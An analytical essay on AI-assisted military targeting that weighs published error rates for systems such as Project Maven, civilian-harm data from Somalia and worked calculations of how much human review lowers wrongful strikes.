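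### A fictional strike, one algorithm at a time

Airwars and AI Now released the interactive study *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* on 28 July 2026. In its fictional story, an analyst has to judge a man mostly from software's analysis of the evidence, whereas a radiologist can look at the original scan. The story's six stages (data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment) do not copy any country's doctrine.

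Two neighbouring countries are at war. Over a month, one army's software scans satellite images of a town across the border and flags twelve sites of unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks every phone that enters the area. The software intercepts and translates a text message from one of these phones, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst can see the original but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

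The software then matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten. Anyone who scores seven or more counts as a member of the opposing army unless the analyst rejects the rating. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence: social media posts with machine-translated captions, contacts (about 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army), six phone calls in two weeks, and three sightings by hacked cameras near a military base. That isn't enough time to review everything, so the analyst skips some of it and confirms the score.

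Commanders quickly sign off and send a drone. Its computer vision labels four people loading trucks as military-aged males, based on their size and gait, and their cargo as large boxes or crates. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected to recent attacks and urges a strike before the convoy leaves. By this point people have made several decisions, but software translated, matched, scored or labelled nearly all the evidence before it reached them.

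Khlaaf's main point about the study is that military AI is a series of algorithms chained together, each with flaws that feed into the next. Suppose a nomination depends on five steps, each right 90 percent of the time independently of the others, and is right only if all five are. It will then be right about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), even though no single step looks bad.

Real chains are not necessarily that fragile. A drone may show an empty field where an earlier report placed a rocket launcher, and separate sources can corroborate a nomination. But corroboration is worth much less when the sources rely on the same tool. In Christo's case, machine translation produces both the phrase that raises the alarm and the captions that appear to confirm his loyalties. If the software handles the dialect badly, what look to the analyst like two separate pieces of evidence may both come from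 the same error.

The study cannot establish how often any of this happens, because the absent translator and the three-minute limit were part of its design. It states that advanced militaries use the technology today, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but this does not show that any of them links the tools in this way. *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("A human in the loop, only on paper"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, highlights one figure about real operations, which the study takes from a recent book on US military AI. In some operations, people took a direct part in only two of six stages and partly supervised one other. The figure applies only to those operations and measures human involvement, not the software's accuracy.

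The study also extends Khlaaf's argument beyond generative AI. Several of the algorithms in the study are older types, such as networks that label objects in drone video and decision-tree models that score people. Their error rates can't be inferred from a chatbot's. Each component would need its own test, and so would the whole chain.

### Deference and institutions

People who distrust human review often conflate Khlaaf's complaint with two others: that people defer to machines, and that armed forces don't give reviewers the time, data or authority to do the job. All three imply that a reviewer's signature proves little, but they call for different remedies.

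Campaigners complain most often that human reviewers defer to the AI. In June 2026 more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in kill chains, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). They warned that a human in the loop risks becoming a means of "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed and scale.

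*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses a near miss that CNN reported in September. During the Iran war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered. Keating thinks it looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI or how the error was discovered, so it could equally be that the analyst was careless and colleagues checked the work just in time.

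The criticism of institutions applies even when the reviewer is not gullible. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that the primary failure is "not technological". In their view, armed forces meet the requirement for a human in the loop on paper, while incentives, political pressure, opaque systems and automation bias undermine it. Woodcock and Dorsey emphasise friction, meaning the delays in which officers verify, doubt and take legal advice. They argue that as software removes those delays, reviewers end up approving its outputs and stop questioning the underlying intelligence. The analyst in Christo's story had three minutes and no translator, which would not have been enough for a proper review however sceptical the analyst had been.

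| Complaint | What goes wrong | Remedy it suggests | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate AI | Too many nominations are wrong | Test first, and do not field what fails | High precision in unfamiliar conditions |
| Deference | Reviewers accept errors they could have caught | Training, and displays that make doubt visible | Reviewers reject most errors planted as a test |
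| Weak institutions | Reviewers have no real chance to check | More time, current data, power to refuse | Reviewers do no better with more time and data |

The critics disagree about priorities. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that focusing on the model's limitations is too narrow, because it suggests a technical problem that engineers could solve. They say the legal problems also come from how armed forces build the software into routines that depend on old or incomplete data. Their example is the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, where in their view AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. A model can accurately reproduce an outdated record, so proving it accurate in that sense would not have protected the school.

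Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay on the same strike, nearly reverses Khlaaf's worry that talk of human oversight hides inaccurate AI. It notes that within days the coverage centered on whether Claude had selected the school, and instead blames "automated bureaucratic machinery". Critics of the institutions worry that talk of AI hides bad record-keeping and the people responsible for it.

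If Khlaaf is right, a much more accurate model would reduce wrongful strikes even if the reviewers were ineffective. If the critics of institutions are right, a command might use the better model to process more targets from the same outdated records. Those who worry about deference would also be concerned that reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

Some of this disagreement depends on what "accuracy" means. Woodcock and Dorsey's objection holds if testers check only whether the model handled its input correctly. But if they check whether, on the day of the strike, the building is what the nomination describes, an outdated record counts as an error no matter who failed to update it. Khlaaf's standard, that a system performs as intended and is fit for purpose, allows the second kind of test, and she holds the people who deploy a system responsible as well as its designers.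 Most of what she says, though, concerns defects in the models, which is little help in deciding how often to recheck a database.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, agrees that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a human is in the loop. But DiNapoli thinks the important question is how much control people keep over the whole process, whereas Khlaaf would have people argue less about control and more about accuracy.

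### Does the debate really crowd out accuracy?

Khlaaf's third step, that arguing over approval diverts scrutiny from accuracy, is the most open to dispute. Testing and review complement each other, because better testing leaves fewer errors for reviewers to find, and reviewers can catch some that the tests missed. An armed force that records which nominations its reviewers reject, and why, also learns something about how the software performs in the field. Someone who takes human review seriously therefore has a reason to ask for accuracy figures.

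Existing policy also requires both human control and testing. OpenAI's contract covers them in the same paragraph, and Directive 3000.09 contains rules on each. The Anthropic dispute involved accuracy too, because Amodei argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that the models are unreliable.

This reply is weakest for the software Khlaaf worries about most, because the directive's testing rules leave out most decision-support programs. The directive also exempts a weapon from senior review if an operator selects its targets, so the presence of a person does reduce official scrutiny of the machine. This supports Khlaaf's claim better than anything she says about public debate.

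Another reply is that analysts without AI make mistakes too. In 1999, US planners working without AI mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a military agency. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, who did not brief colleagues on uncertainty or ask where their data came from. If people working alone are wrong more often than people working with a flawed model, removing the model would lead to more deaths. But Schneider also said that AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

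Woodcock and Dorsey object that comparing AI with human beings misses the point, since the two produce strikes together. Their objection is a reason to compare operations that use the software with similar ones that do not, with people making decisions in both. Shabibi looked at Somalia, where US forces introduced Project Maven's algorithms in December 2017. She found that civilian harm increased, and she found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the military keeps secret which strikes used the algorithms. The increase may also have had other causes, since the project's integration lead described Somalia at the time as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US campaigns.

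Khlaaf accepts that a person was in the loop but doubts that the person made the targets much more accurate. Some defenders respond to a different claim, that people had dropped out of the loop. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), for example, rejects that idea and insists that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran.

The rest of her argument does not depend on the claim about crowding out. If targeting software is often wrong and reviewers miss most of its errors, fielding it is dangerous even if newspapers and legislators give accuracy enough attention. Public neglect of accuracy would be much less deadly, though still regrettable, if reviewers caught most errors.

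### What would refute each step

The claim that generative AI is often wrong in unfamiliar situations can be tested. Testers could run a system on nominations from a region that its developers had not used for training, and investigators could later establish what each target was. If precision stayed high when the terrain, the dialect and the enemy's habits changed, Khlaaf would be wrong about that system. The result would apply only to the version and task tested. A single accuracy percentage for "AI" cannot prove her right either, because accuracy can differ between versions and tasks.

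The claim about reviewers can also be tested. A command could mix nominations it knows to be wrong in with the real ones, with a safeguard to stop any of them from reaching a weapon, and count how many the reviewers reject at a wartime pace. It would also need to count the correct nominations they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Experiments on deference in other settings offer some guidance, but they cannot replace a test with military staff, real interfaces and real deadlines.

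The claim that debate about human review crowds out attention to accuracy is harder to test. Researchers could compare how thoroughly the Pentagon tests systems whose output a person approves and similar systems without that approval. If it tested both equally well, the claim would be much weaker. Khlaaf cites no such comparison, and the secrecy around military testing makes one difficult for outsiders. Counting newspaper articles on each subject would be easier, but it would not show that attention to one had caused neglect of the other.

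The last step, that armed forces should prove a system fit before using it, is a judgement about who should bear the risk while the evidence is missing, so no measurement can refute it. Khlaaf puts the burden of proof on the armed force, as a regulator would put it on an aircraft manufacturer. The best argument against her is that waiting also does harm if the existing way of choosing targets kills more civilians than the new one would. An armed force that wants to make that argument needs to know the error rates of both methods.

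## Published error rates for targeting AI, and what they measure

The best-known comparison of targeting software with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Project Maven's computer vision identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Air Force Times repeated these figures in March 2026 in a story about the strike on the school in Minab.

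The story credits Bloomberg but uses the present tense, so a reader could easily think the figures are results from the Iran war. Khlaaf invited the same mistake that month in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026). She said Maven, which US forces were using in Iran, has low accuracy rates, and mentioned only afterward that the investigation behind the figure was two years old. The figures are for models from 2024 or earlier. The Pentagon has published no accuracy rate for the models it used against Iran.

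Air Force Times does not report when the test took place, how many images it used, what kinds of object they showed, or whether the analysts and the software looked at the same images. Overall, Maven made two and a half times as many mistakes as the analysts (40 per 100 objects against 16). But there is no bad-weather figure for the analysts, who also see less through haze, so it would be unfair to compare their overall accuracy of 84 percent with Maven's 30 percent in bad weather.

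"Correctly identified" is also ambiguous. If a set of images contains 100 tanks and the software labels 60 of them as tanks, it has found 60 percent of the tanks, but that figure does not reflect how many farm lorries it also labelled as tanks. These errors matter far more to civilians, and they can be numerous even when overall accuracy is high, because most objects in drone footage are not targets.

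Maven's first models did worse. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Manson's book puts their detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. These figures and Bloomberg's may come from different tests, so the difference between them is not reliable evidence of steady progress. Both sets suggest that terrain and weather affect a model's accuracy so much that a single percentage describes it poorly.

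Camouflage has a similar effect. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are hidden. This is a practitioner's estimate of missed targets and doesn't cover civilians mistaken for soldiers. He thinks the software works better in large offensives, when less is camouflaged.

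### Two Air Force trials

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, disclosed the result to the news site Defense One and called the model "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The gap between the two percentages may be more dangerous than the low accuracy. A reviewer who looked at 100 labels, each marked 90 percent, would expect about 10 mistakes, but about 75 of the labels would be wrong. Simpson's explanation is not very reassuring, because a war will often look different from the data that engineers collected before it. The published account omits the number of objects the Air Force tested.

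A later trial, DASH-2, tested a different task, choosing the aircraft and weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The Air Force ran it for two weeks in the summer of 2025 at a battle laboratory in Las Vegas. Six industry teams and one from the laboratory watched human crews work and wrote software to help them. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce 10 courses of action, while people working alone took 16 minutes to produce three. But Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the trials, said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He added that two weeks had left too little time to build in checks.

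In the general's example, the software ignored a constraint rather than making something up, although the headline's term for such failures is "hallucinations". The difference matters because engineers can add a rule about cloud cover, as he expects them to, more easily than they can stop a language model from inventing facts. David Ware of the consulting firm McKinsey pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that other kinds of AI also have trouble with accuracy and bias.

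General Claude did not give the share of unusable options, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. The software saved enough time that an officer could spend a minute and a half checking each of the 10 options and still finish no later than the crew that worked without it. This was also a favourable case for human review, because a crew member can check the weather without the software. The trial offers no evidence on whether people would notice that the target itself was wrong.

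### Where the 50 percent claim comes from

Khlaaf's claim that generative AI is right about half the time seems to have entered the debate on 5 March 2026, less than a week into the Iran war. *Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026) collected experts' comments on the conflict. In hers, Khlaaf wrote that generative AI algorithms fabricate outputs "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". Her statement, which is also on the AI Now Institute's website, does not specify a model, task or test.

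Her accuracy figure changed as she repeated it. On PBS on 18 March, she said that the average accuracy of "these models" was as low as 50 percent. She had just given the 30 percent figure for Maven, so it is unclear whether she meant language models or computer vision. Three days later, *Streamlining the kill chain* (Gupta, 2026) reported her as saying that language models are often 50 percent accurate or worse, and put the accuracy of Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems at 25 to 30 percent in some cases. As Keating notes, that is hard to reconcile with the errors of up to 10 percent that +972 Magazine reported for Lavender. In August, she gave Democracy Now! a figure of 30 to 60 percent.

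The range of 30 to 60 percent may come from Bloomberg's figures for Maven, which have the same end points. If so, results for specialised image software were used to describe AI in general. She may instead have had tests of factual recall in mind. On one such test, HalluLens, leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries, according to War on the Rocks. A rate of 50 percent falls well within that range, but so do much lower and much higher rates.

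Khlaaf told PBS that 50 percent is not far from flipping a coin. That comparison works only for questions with two equally likely answers. A translator who gets half of a hundred difficult sentences right does far better than chance, because there are many ways to get a sentence wrong. That translator may still be far too unreliable to put people on a target list, so Khlaaf's criticism does not depend on the comparison.

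She also argues that commercial general-purpose models are much less accurate on military tasks than the military's purpose-built models, and told PBS that a lot of research shows this. But in published figures, the Air Force's purpose-built model was right only a quarter of the time, and the accuracy of Maven's fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. A language model that really was right half the time would beat both figures, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much.

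### What tests of general models leave out

Results on HalluLens differ widely, which is a reason to distrust any single percentage for generative AI. According to War on the Rocks, the reliability of leading models varies enormously by task, so a score on one test is a poor guide to performance on a different task, such as identifying a military depot from intelligence reports.

A model's score on a single try can also understate the risk when the model repeats the task. Suppose a model reads a satellite image of the fuel depot correctly 98 percent of the time and examines a new image every morning. If its errors are independent, it has about a 45 percent chance of misreading at least one of 30 images (1 − 0.98³⁰).

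An analyst could run each image through the model several times and treat any difference between the results as a warning, but this would not reveal an error that the model makes every time. A model may also misidentify what is in an image, such as seeing a building that is not there, and then reason correctly from that mistake.

General tests cannot settle Khlaaf's narrower claim that the models are wrong too often at targeting. HalluLens uses short factual queries, but reading radar or infrared imagery is a visual task that takes training. The tests also don't include an adversary who uses decoys or camouflage to deceive the model. Their questions have known answers, while the record behind a target nomination may be out of date.

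A classified system may use an older version of the model on the public leaderboard, or a version that a company has trained further on military data. That training could make the model better at the task than its public scores suggest. Khlaaf complained to PBS that the companies often evaluate these adapted systems themselves. War on the Rocks adds that generative models change constantly, unlike the narrower systems the Pentagon has used for years, so testing a model once before deployment is no longer enough.

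| System and task | Date | Published result | Number of cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Maven models, detecting objects in new terrain | From 2017 | Below 30 percent, at times below 10 | Not given | Bot Mutiny, citing Manson through The Intercept |
| Experimental Air Force targeting model | 2021 | About 25 percent right, at 90 percent confidence | Not given | Air Force Times, citing Defense One |
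| Maven, identifying objects | Published 2024 | About 60 percent; below 30 in bad conditions; analysts 84 | Not given | Air Force Times, citing Bloomberg |
| DASH-2 software, matching weapons to targets | Summer 2025 | 10 options in about 8 seconds, some not viable | Share not given | The War Zone |
| Generative AI, no task specified | March 2026 | "50% accuracy" | No test named | Hendrix and colleagues |
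| Leading general models, short factual queries (HalluLens) | Not given | Hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent | Not given | War on the Rocks |

None of the rows reports how many nominations were wrong, or the number of cases behind a percentage.

### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars records to count what happened on the ground in Somalia, rather than relying on test scores. According to Manson, US special forces at Baledogle airbase received Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before that date and 153 in the two years after.

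The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven before Maven's arrival to more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. There were about 0.39 deaths per strike in the first period and 0.52 in the second. If the ratio had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes in the second period would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher number of strikes and about 19 from the higher toll per strike. Maven could still have contributed to the increase, because it was meant to help the military find more targets. Even if software has the same error rate as the analysts it assists, it will contribute to more deaths if it leads to twice as many attacks.

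The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but this is weak evidence that the underlying rate changed. If the rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four. Even a much clearer gap would not show what caused it.

The most obvious rival explanation is a change in the rules. The Intercept reported in 2019 that President Trump had designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The designation lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who led US special operations in Africa until June 2017, said that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically", and that the command then carried out strikes it would previously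 have ruled out. US airstrikes rose from 14 in 2016 to 47 in 2018.

The looser rules applied to the last nine months of Shabibi's "before" period and to all of the "after" period, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two changes. Shabibi acknowledges other factors, including these rules, the approval of strikes lower down the chain of command and the wider use of private contractors. A better test would compare March to December 2017 with 2018, because the looser rules were in force throughout both periods. The 2017 period is short, so the numbers would be small, but this comparison would remove the most important confounding factor.

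Bolduc said that the military treated all men of military age as legitimate targets if they were with suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab in places it classed as supportive of the group. Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, disputed this. If he was right, software could have followed the command's criteria exactly and still nominated civilians as targets, and no measure of its technical accuracy would have counted this as a mistake.

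The underlying records are uncertain as well. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, published a critique of how Airwars attributes strikes to the United States. Some attributions relied on general references to "international partners", which could also include other forces fighting in Somalia, and some on a single source. As of December 2025, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents that the military had confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. Shabibi's minimum for four of those years is 104, more than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign, so the new analysis probably includes reports that Airwars considers weaker.

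The official count is much lower, with five civilian deaths confirmed by the US military. The military has also changed its account of individual strikes. In April 2018 it announced that an attack near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but a year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead.

The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven made targeting in Somalia less accurate. It is evidence against the claim that the technology made strikes there visibly safer, because the available figures worsened. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to protecting civilians, but the reply Bot Mutiny quotes contains no measurement.

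### How often people are wrong without AI

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. US forces had followed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker driving a white car, for about eight hours and mistaken him for an Islamic State bomber. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, notes that the United States called the strike a "tragic mistake". She lists it with the 2015 US attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people.

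The 2021 Kabul drone strike is the usual example of human error in targeting. People watched a car for hours and still mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack, which shows that long observation does not guarantee a correct identification. They may have used some AI, since Maven had existed for four years and the military seldom discloses where it used the software, but no public account attributes the mistake to an algorithm.

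Cases from before December 2017 are cleaner in that respect, because Maven had not yet reached Iraq and Syria. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from the air war there. In November 2015, US forces in Ramadi watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object", which was actually a child, into an Islamic State position and struck the building. In another article from the investigation, on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Azmat Khan described a July 2016 raid near the Syrian village of Tokhar. Special operations forces believed they had bombed three staging areas and reported 85 fighters killed, but they had hit houses.

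These cases show that people make the kind of mistake that critics fear from AI, but they do not give an error rate. The 1,300 reports are allegations, some possibly unfounded, and they include accurate strikes that killed bystanders as well as strikes on the wrong target. They also omit civilian deaths that nobody reported. To calculate how often analysts chose the wrong target, a researcher would need the total number of targets and an independent finding on whether each was correct.

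*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), from the defence research organisation CNA, comes closer to a systematic account. Its researchers reviewed thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to determine how each kind of harm occurred. In one, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked a place where there were civilians and friendly forces. CNA was looking for problems that AI might solve, and a program that warned the pilot of friendly troops at those coordinates might well have prevented the attack. The study explains how people make mistakes, but a different study would be needed to establish whether they make them more often without Maven than with it.

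The analysts' 84 percent is thus the only human rate published alongside one for the software, and it covers object identification. Neither Kabul nor Ramadi was simply a failure to identify an object. In Kabul, analysts correctly identified a car but were wrong about the man driving it.

### What remains secret

The Pentagon has not released results from testing the current Maven models, or the language models that work alongside them, on military data. The number of US strikes that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is classified. For some strikes, including the one that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq in February 2024, the military says it cannot find out whether Maven assisted. The military later judged it "more likely than not" that this strike had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, but nobody can say whether those deaths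 should count as software errors. Khlaaf told PBS that a feature to record whether a recommendation came from AI would be trivial to build.

The military also does not publish how many nominations its human reviewers reject, how long they spend on each, or how often a rejected target later turns out to have been genuine. Defense One (2026) found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon monitors the effects of AI on the people who use it, and a former senior official suggested that the urgency of deployment might be why. The same official said that after about two weeks of any war, commanders work through their prepared targets and start demanding new ones. Error rates for both analysts and software could therefore differ substantially between the first day of a campaign and the third week.

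Counting errors also requires people to investigate after a strike, and there are now fewer investigators. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90 percent and reduced Central Command's casualty assessment team from 10 people to one. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm for Somalia. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 airstrikes there that year by 3 December 2026.

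Software may do some of the remaining assessment. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another of the experts whose comments Hendrix and colleagues collected, cited reports that AI models were evaluating strikes in Iran afterward, and asked whether that was appropriate. If a model that misclassified a civilian depot as a military one also writes the damage report, the military may record the strike as a success.

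## How much a human check can lower the error rate

Armed forces keep the relevant figures secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how many wrongful strikes human review prevents, but they can work out how good a reviewer would have to be to prevent most of them. Unless a sentence names a source, the numbers below are illustrative round figures, not estimates for Maven or any other system.

### From accuracy to precision

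Suppose software scans 100,000 buildings, of which 2,000, or 2 percent, are military targets. It correctly classifies 90 percent of the targets and 90 percent of the other buildings. It therefore flags 1,800 targets and misses 200, and it wrongly flags 9,800 of the other 98,000 buildings. Only 1,800 of the 11,600 flagged buildings are targets, so the software's precision is 15.5 percent.

The software's overall accuracy is still 90 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98 percent. Precision is low because there are 49 other buildings for every target, so even a modest error rate on those buildings produces more false nominations than there are targets. To reach a precision of 90 percent while still finding 1,800 targets, the software could wrongly flag only 200 of the 98,000 buildings that are not targets, which means being right about 99.8 percent of them.

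If half the buildings had been targets, the same software would have had a precision of 90 percent. A supplier who tests on equal numbers of tanks and tractors can truthfully report that figure even if most of the software's nominations in the field are wrong.

A command can raise precision by requiring stronger evidence before the software flags anyone, but it will then miss more genuine targets. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) illustrates this with hypothetical software that looks for signs of membership in an armed group. If the command requires a person to show every sign, 99 percent of the people flagged are members, but half of all members go unflagged. If it accepts a 90 percent match, the software finds more members but also flags more civilians.

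### What the reviewer removes

Let p be the software's precision, c the reviewer's catch rate (which Wolf calls the detection rate) and r the share of correct nominations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of approved strikes that are wrong is then:

(1 − p)(1 − c) / [(1 − p)(1 − c) + p(1 − r)]

The error rate after review is the number of wrong nominations the reviewer approves divided by all the nominations the reviewer approves. If there are 1,000 nominations, with a precision of 90 percent, and the reviewer rejects no correct ones, the reviewer approves 900 correct nominations plus any of the 100 wrong ones that they miss.

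| Catch rate | Wrong nominations approved | Correct nominations approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 5% | 95 | 900 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |

All three reviewers could truthfully say that a person approved every strike, even though one of them makes almost no difference to the error rate and another removes nine errors in ten.

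Human reviewers can catch a large share of software errors, at least in tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a US trial in which software working alone had a precision of 44 percent and people working alone about 85 percent. When the software told analysts where to look and they vetted what it found, the result exceeded 95 percent, in about an hour instead of more than five. If all three figures measure precision, they imply that the analysts rejected at least 96 percent of the software's mistakes. The published account is too brief to confirm that the figures are comparable, or to show whether the analysts worked under anything like wartime pressure.

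Even a good reviewer will approve many wrong strikes if precision is low enough. Someone who caught 90 percent of the 9,800 false nominations in the opening example would still approve 980 of them alongside 1,800 correct ones, so 35 percent of the strikes would be wrong. A command can also misjudge the precision of the nominations. If it believes precision is 90 percent and its reviewers catch half the errors, it will expect about 5 percent of strikes to be wrong. If precision is actually 25 percent, as it was for the overconfident Air Force model of 2021, 60 percent of strikes will be wrong.

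If human review halves the errors of a system that is wrong two times in ten, it spares ten people or buildings in every 100 nominations. If the system is wrong once in 100, halving its errors spares one in every 200. The legal duty to take feasible precautions involves weighing the benefit to civilians against the military disadvantage. Wolf therefore argues that the first precaution is to establish the error rate, because a command that hasn't done so cannot know which further checks the law requires.

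The catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers notice multiplied by the share of noticed errors that they manage to stop. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-aid payments, separates these two steps. In its standard case, AI flags 80 percent of the errors it can detect, and staff correct 80 percent of the real errors it flags, so only 64 percent of detectable errors get fixed. In targeting, an error that an analyst notices still goes uncaught if the analyst cannot get anyone to suspend the strike.

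### Rejecting more without checking better

A reviewer can catch any share of the wrong nominations by rejecting enough nominations overall. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 30 percent at random will, on average, reject 30 of the wrong ones and 270 of the 900 correct ones. The command then carries out 700 strikes, of which 70 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 percent. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong nominations than of the correct ones.

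Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study radar operators and medical diagnosis, distinguishes two properties of a reviewer. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell wrong nominations from correct ones, and the *criterion* is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before rejecting a nomination. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to AI-assisted decisions and warns that ordinary performance scores can hide differences in the criterion.

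Suppose that wrong nominations look more suspicious than correct ones by one standard deviation on average, and that suspicion follows a bell curve in both groups. With 1,000 nominations and a precision of 90 percent, the criterion makes this difference:

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations caught | Correct nominations rejected | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 31% | 7% | 7.6% |
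| Moderate | 69% | 31% | 4.7% |
| Strict | 90% | 61% | 2.8% |

All three reviewers distinguish correct nominations from wrong ones equally well. The strict reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors only by rejecting most of the genuine targets, which few commanders would tolerate for long. If better evidence widened the gap between correct and wrong nominations from one standard deviation to two, a reviewer who caught 90 percent of the errors would reject 24 percent of the correct nominations, and 1.4 percent of the approved strikes would be wrong.

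Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore moves them to a lower row of the table, whereas better evidence improves the results in every row. The evidence also has to arrive in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as a signal detection task, sets a precondition that signs of a problem be accessible, observable and timely for the person on duty.

Under the same theory, a reviewer should lean towards accepting what a good system flags, because the flag is itself evidence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with an alarm does best by using two criteria, an easier one when the alarm has sounded and a stricter one when it has not. A reviewer who has been given an inflated precision figure for the system can therefore fall into automation bias even while reasoning correctly.

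### Errors the reviewer cannot see

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer could in principle catch every wrong nomination. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 mistakes come from a database that the reviewer also relies on. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the other 60 misses six of them and all of the 40, so 46 wrong nominations go through. The reviewer then catches only 54 percent of all the mistakes, and 4.9 percent of the approved strikes are wrong instead of 1.1 percent. Even a reviewer who caught all 60 would let the other 40 through. In the food-aid simulation, too, the AI misses some types of error even when it flags every error it can detect.

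Reviewers can get past the ceiling only by using information the software did not use. Wolf distinguishes between rechecking the software's data and applying a test the software did not apply. An officer with only that data and a few minutes can hardly retrace how hundreds of indicators produced a score, and in practice will ask whether the result looks right. Ordering a new satellite image of the fuel depot, or asking someone who knows which lorries fill up there, could expose a mistake in the database. Such a test catches only the errors it bears on. Confirming that a proposed target is male, for example, can reveal that the software has flagged a woman, but not that it has wrongly flagged a man.

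Nuclear engineers have used the same calculation for decades to estimate how often a second human action fails after an earlier one has failed. In the standard method, THERP, the probability of a second failure is a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence between the two actions and k is the probability that the second would fail on its own. If a is 40 percent and k is 10 percent, the result is 46 percent, the same as the share of errors that got past the reviewer above.

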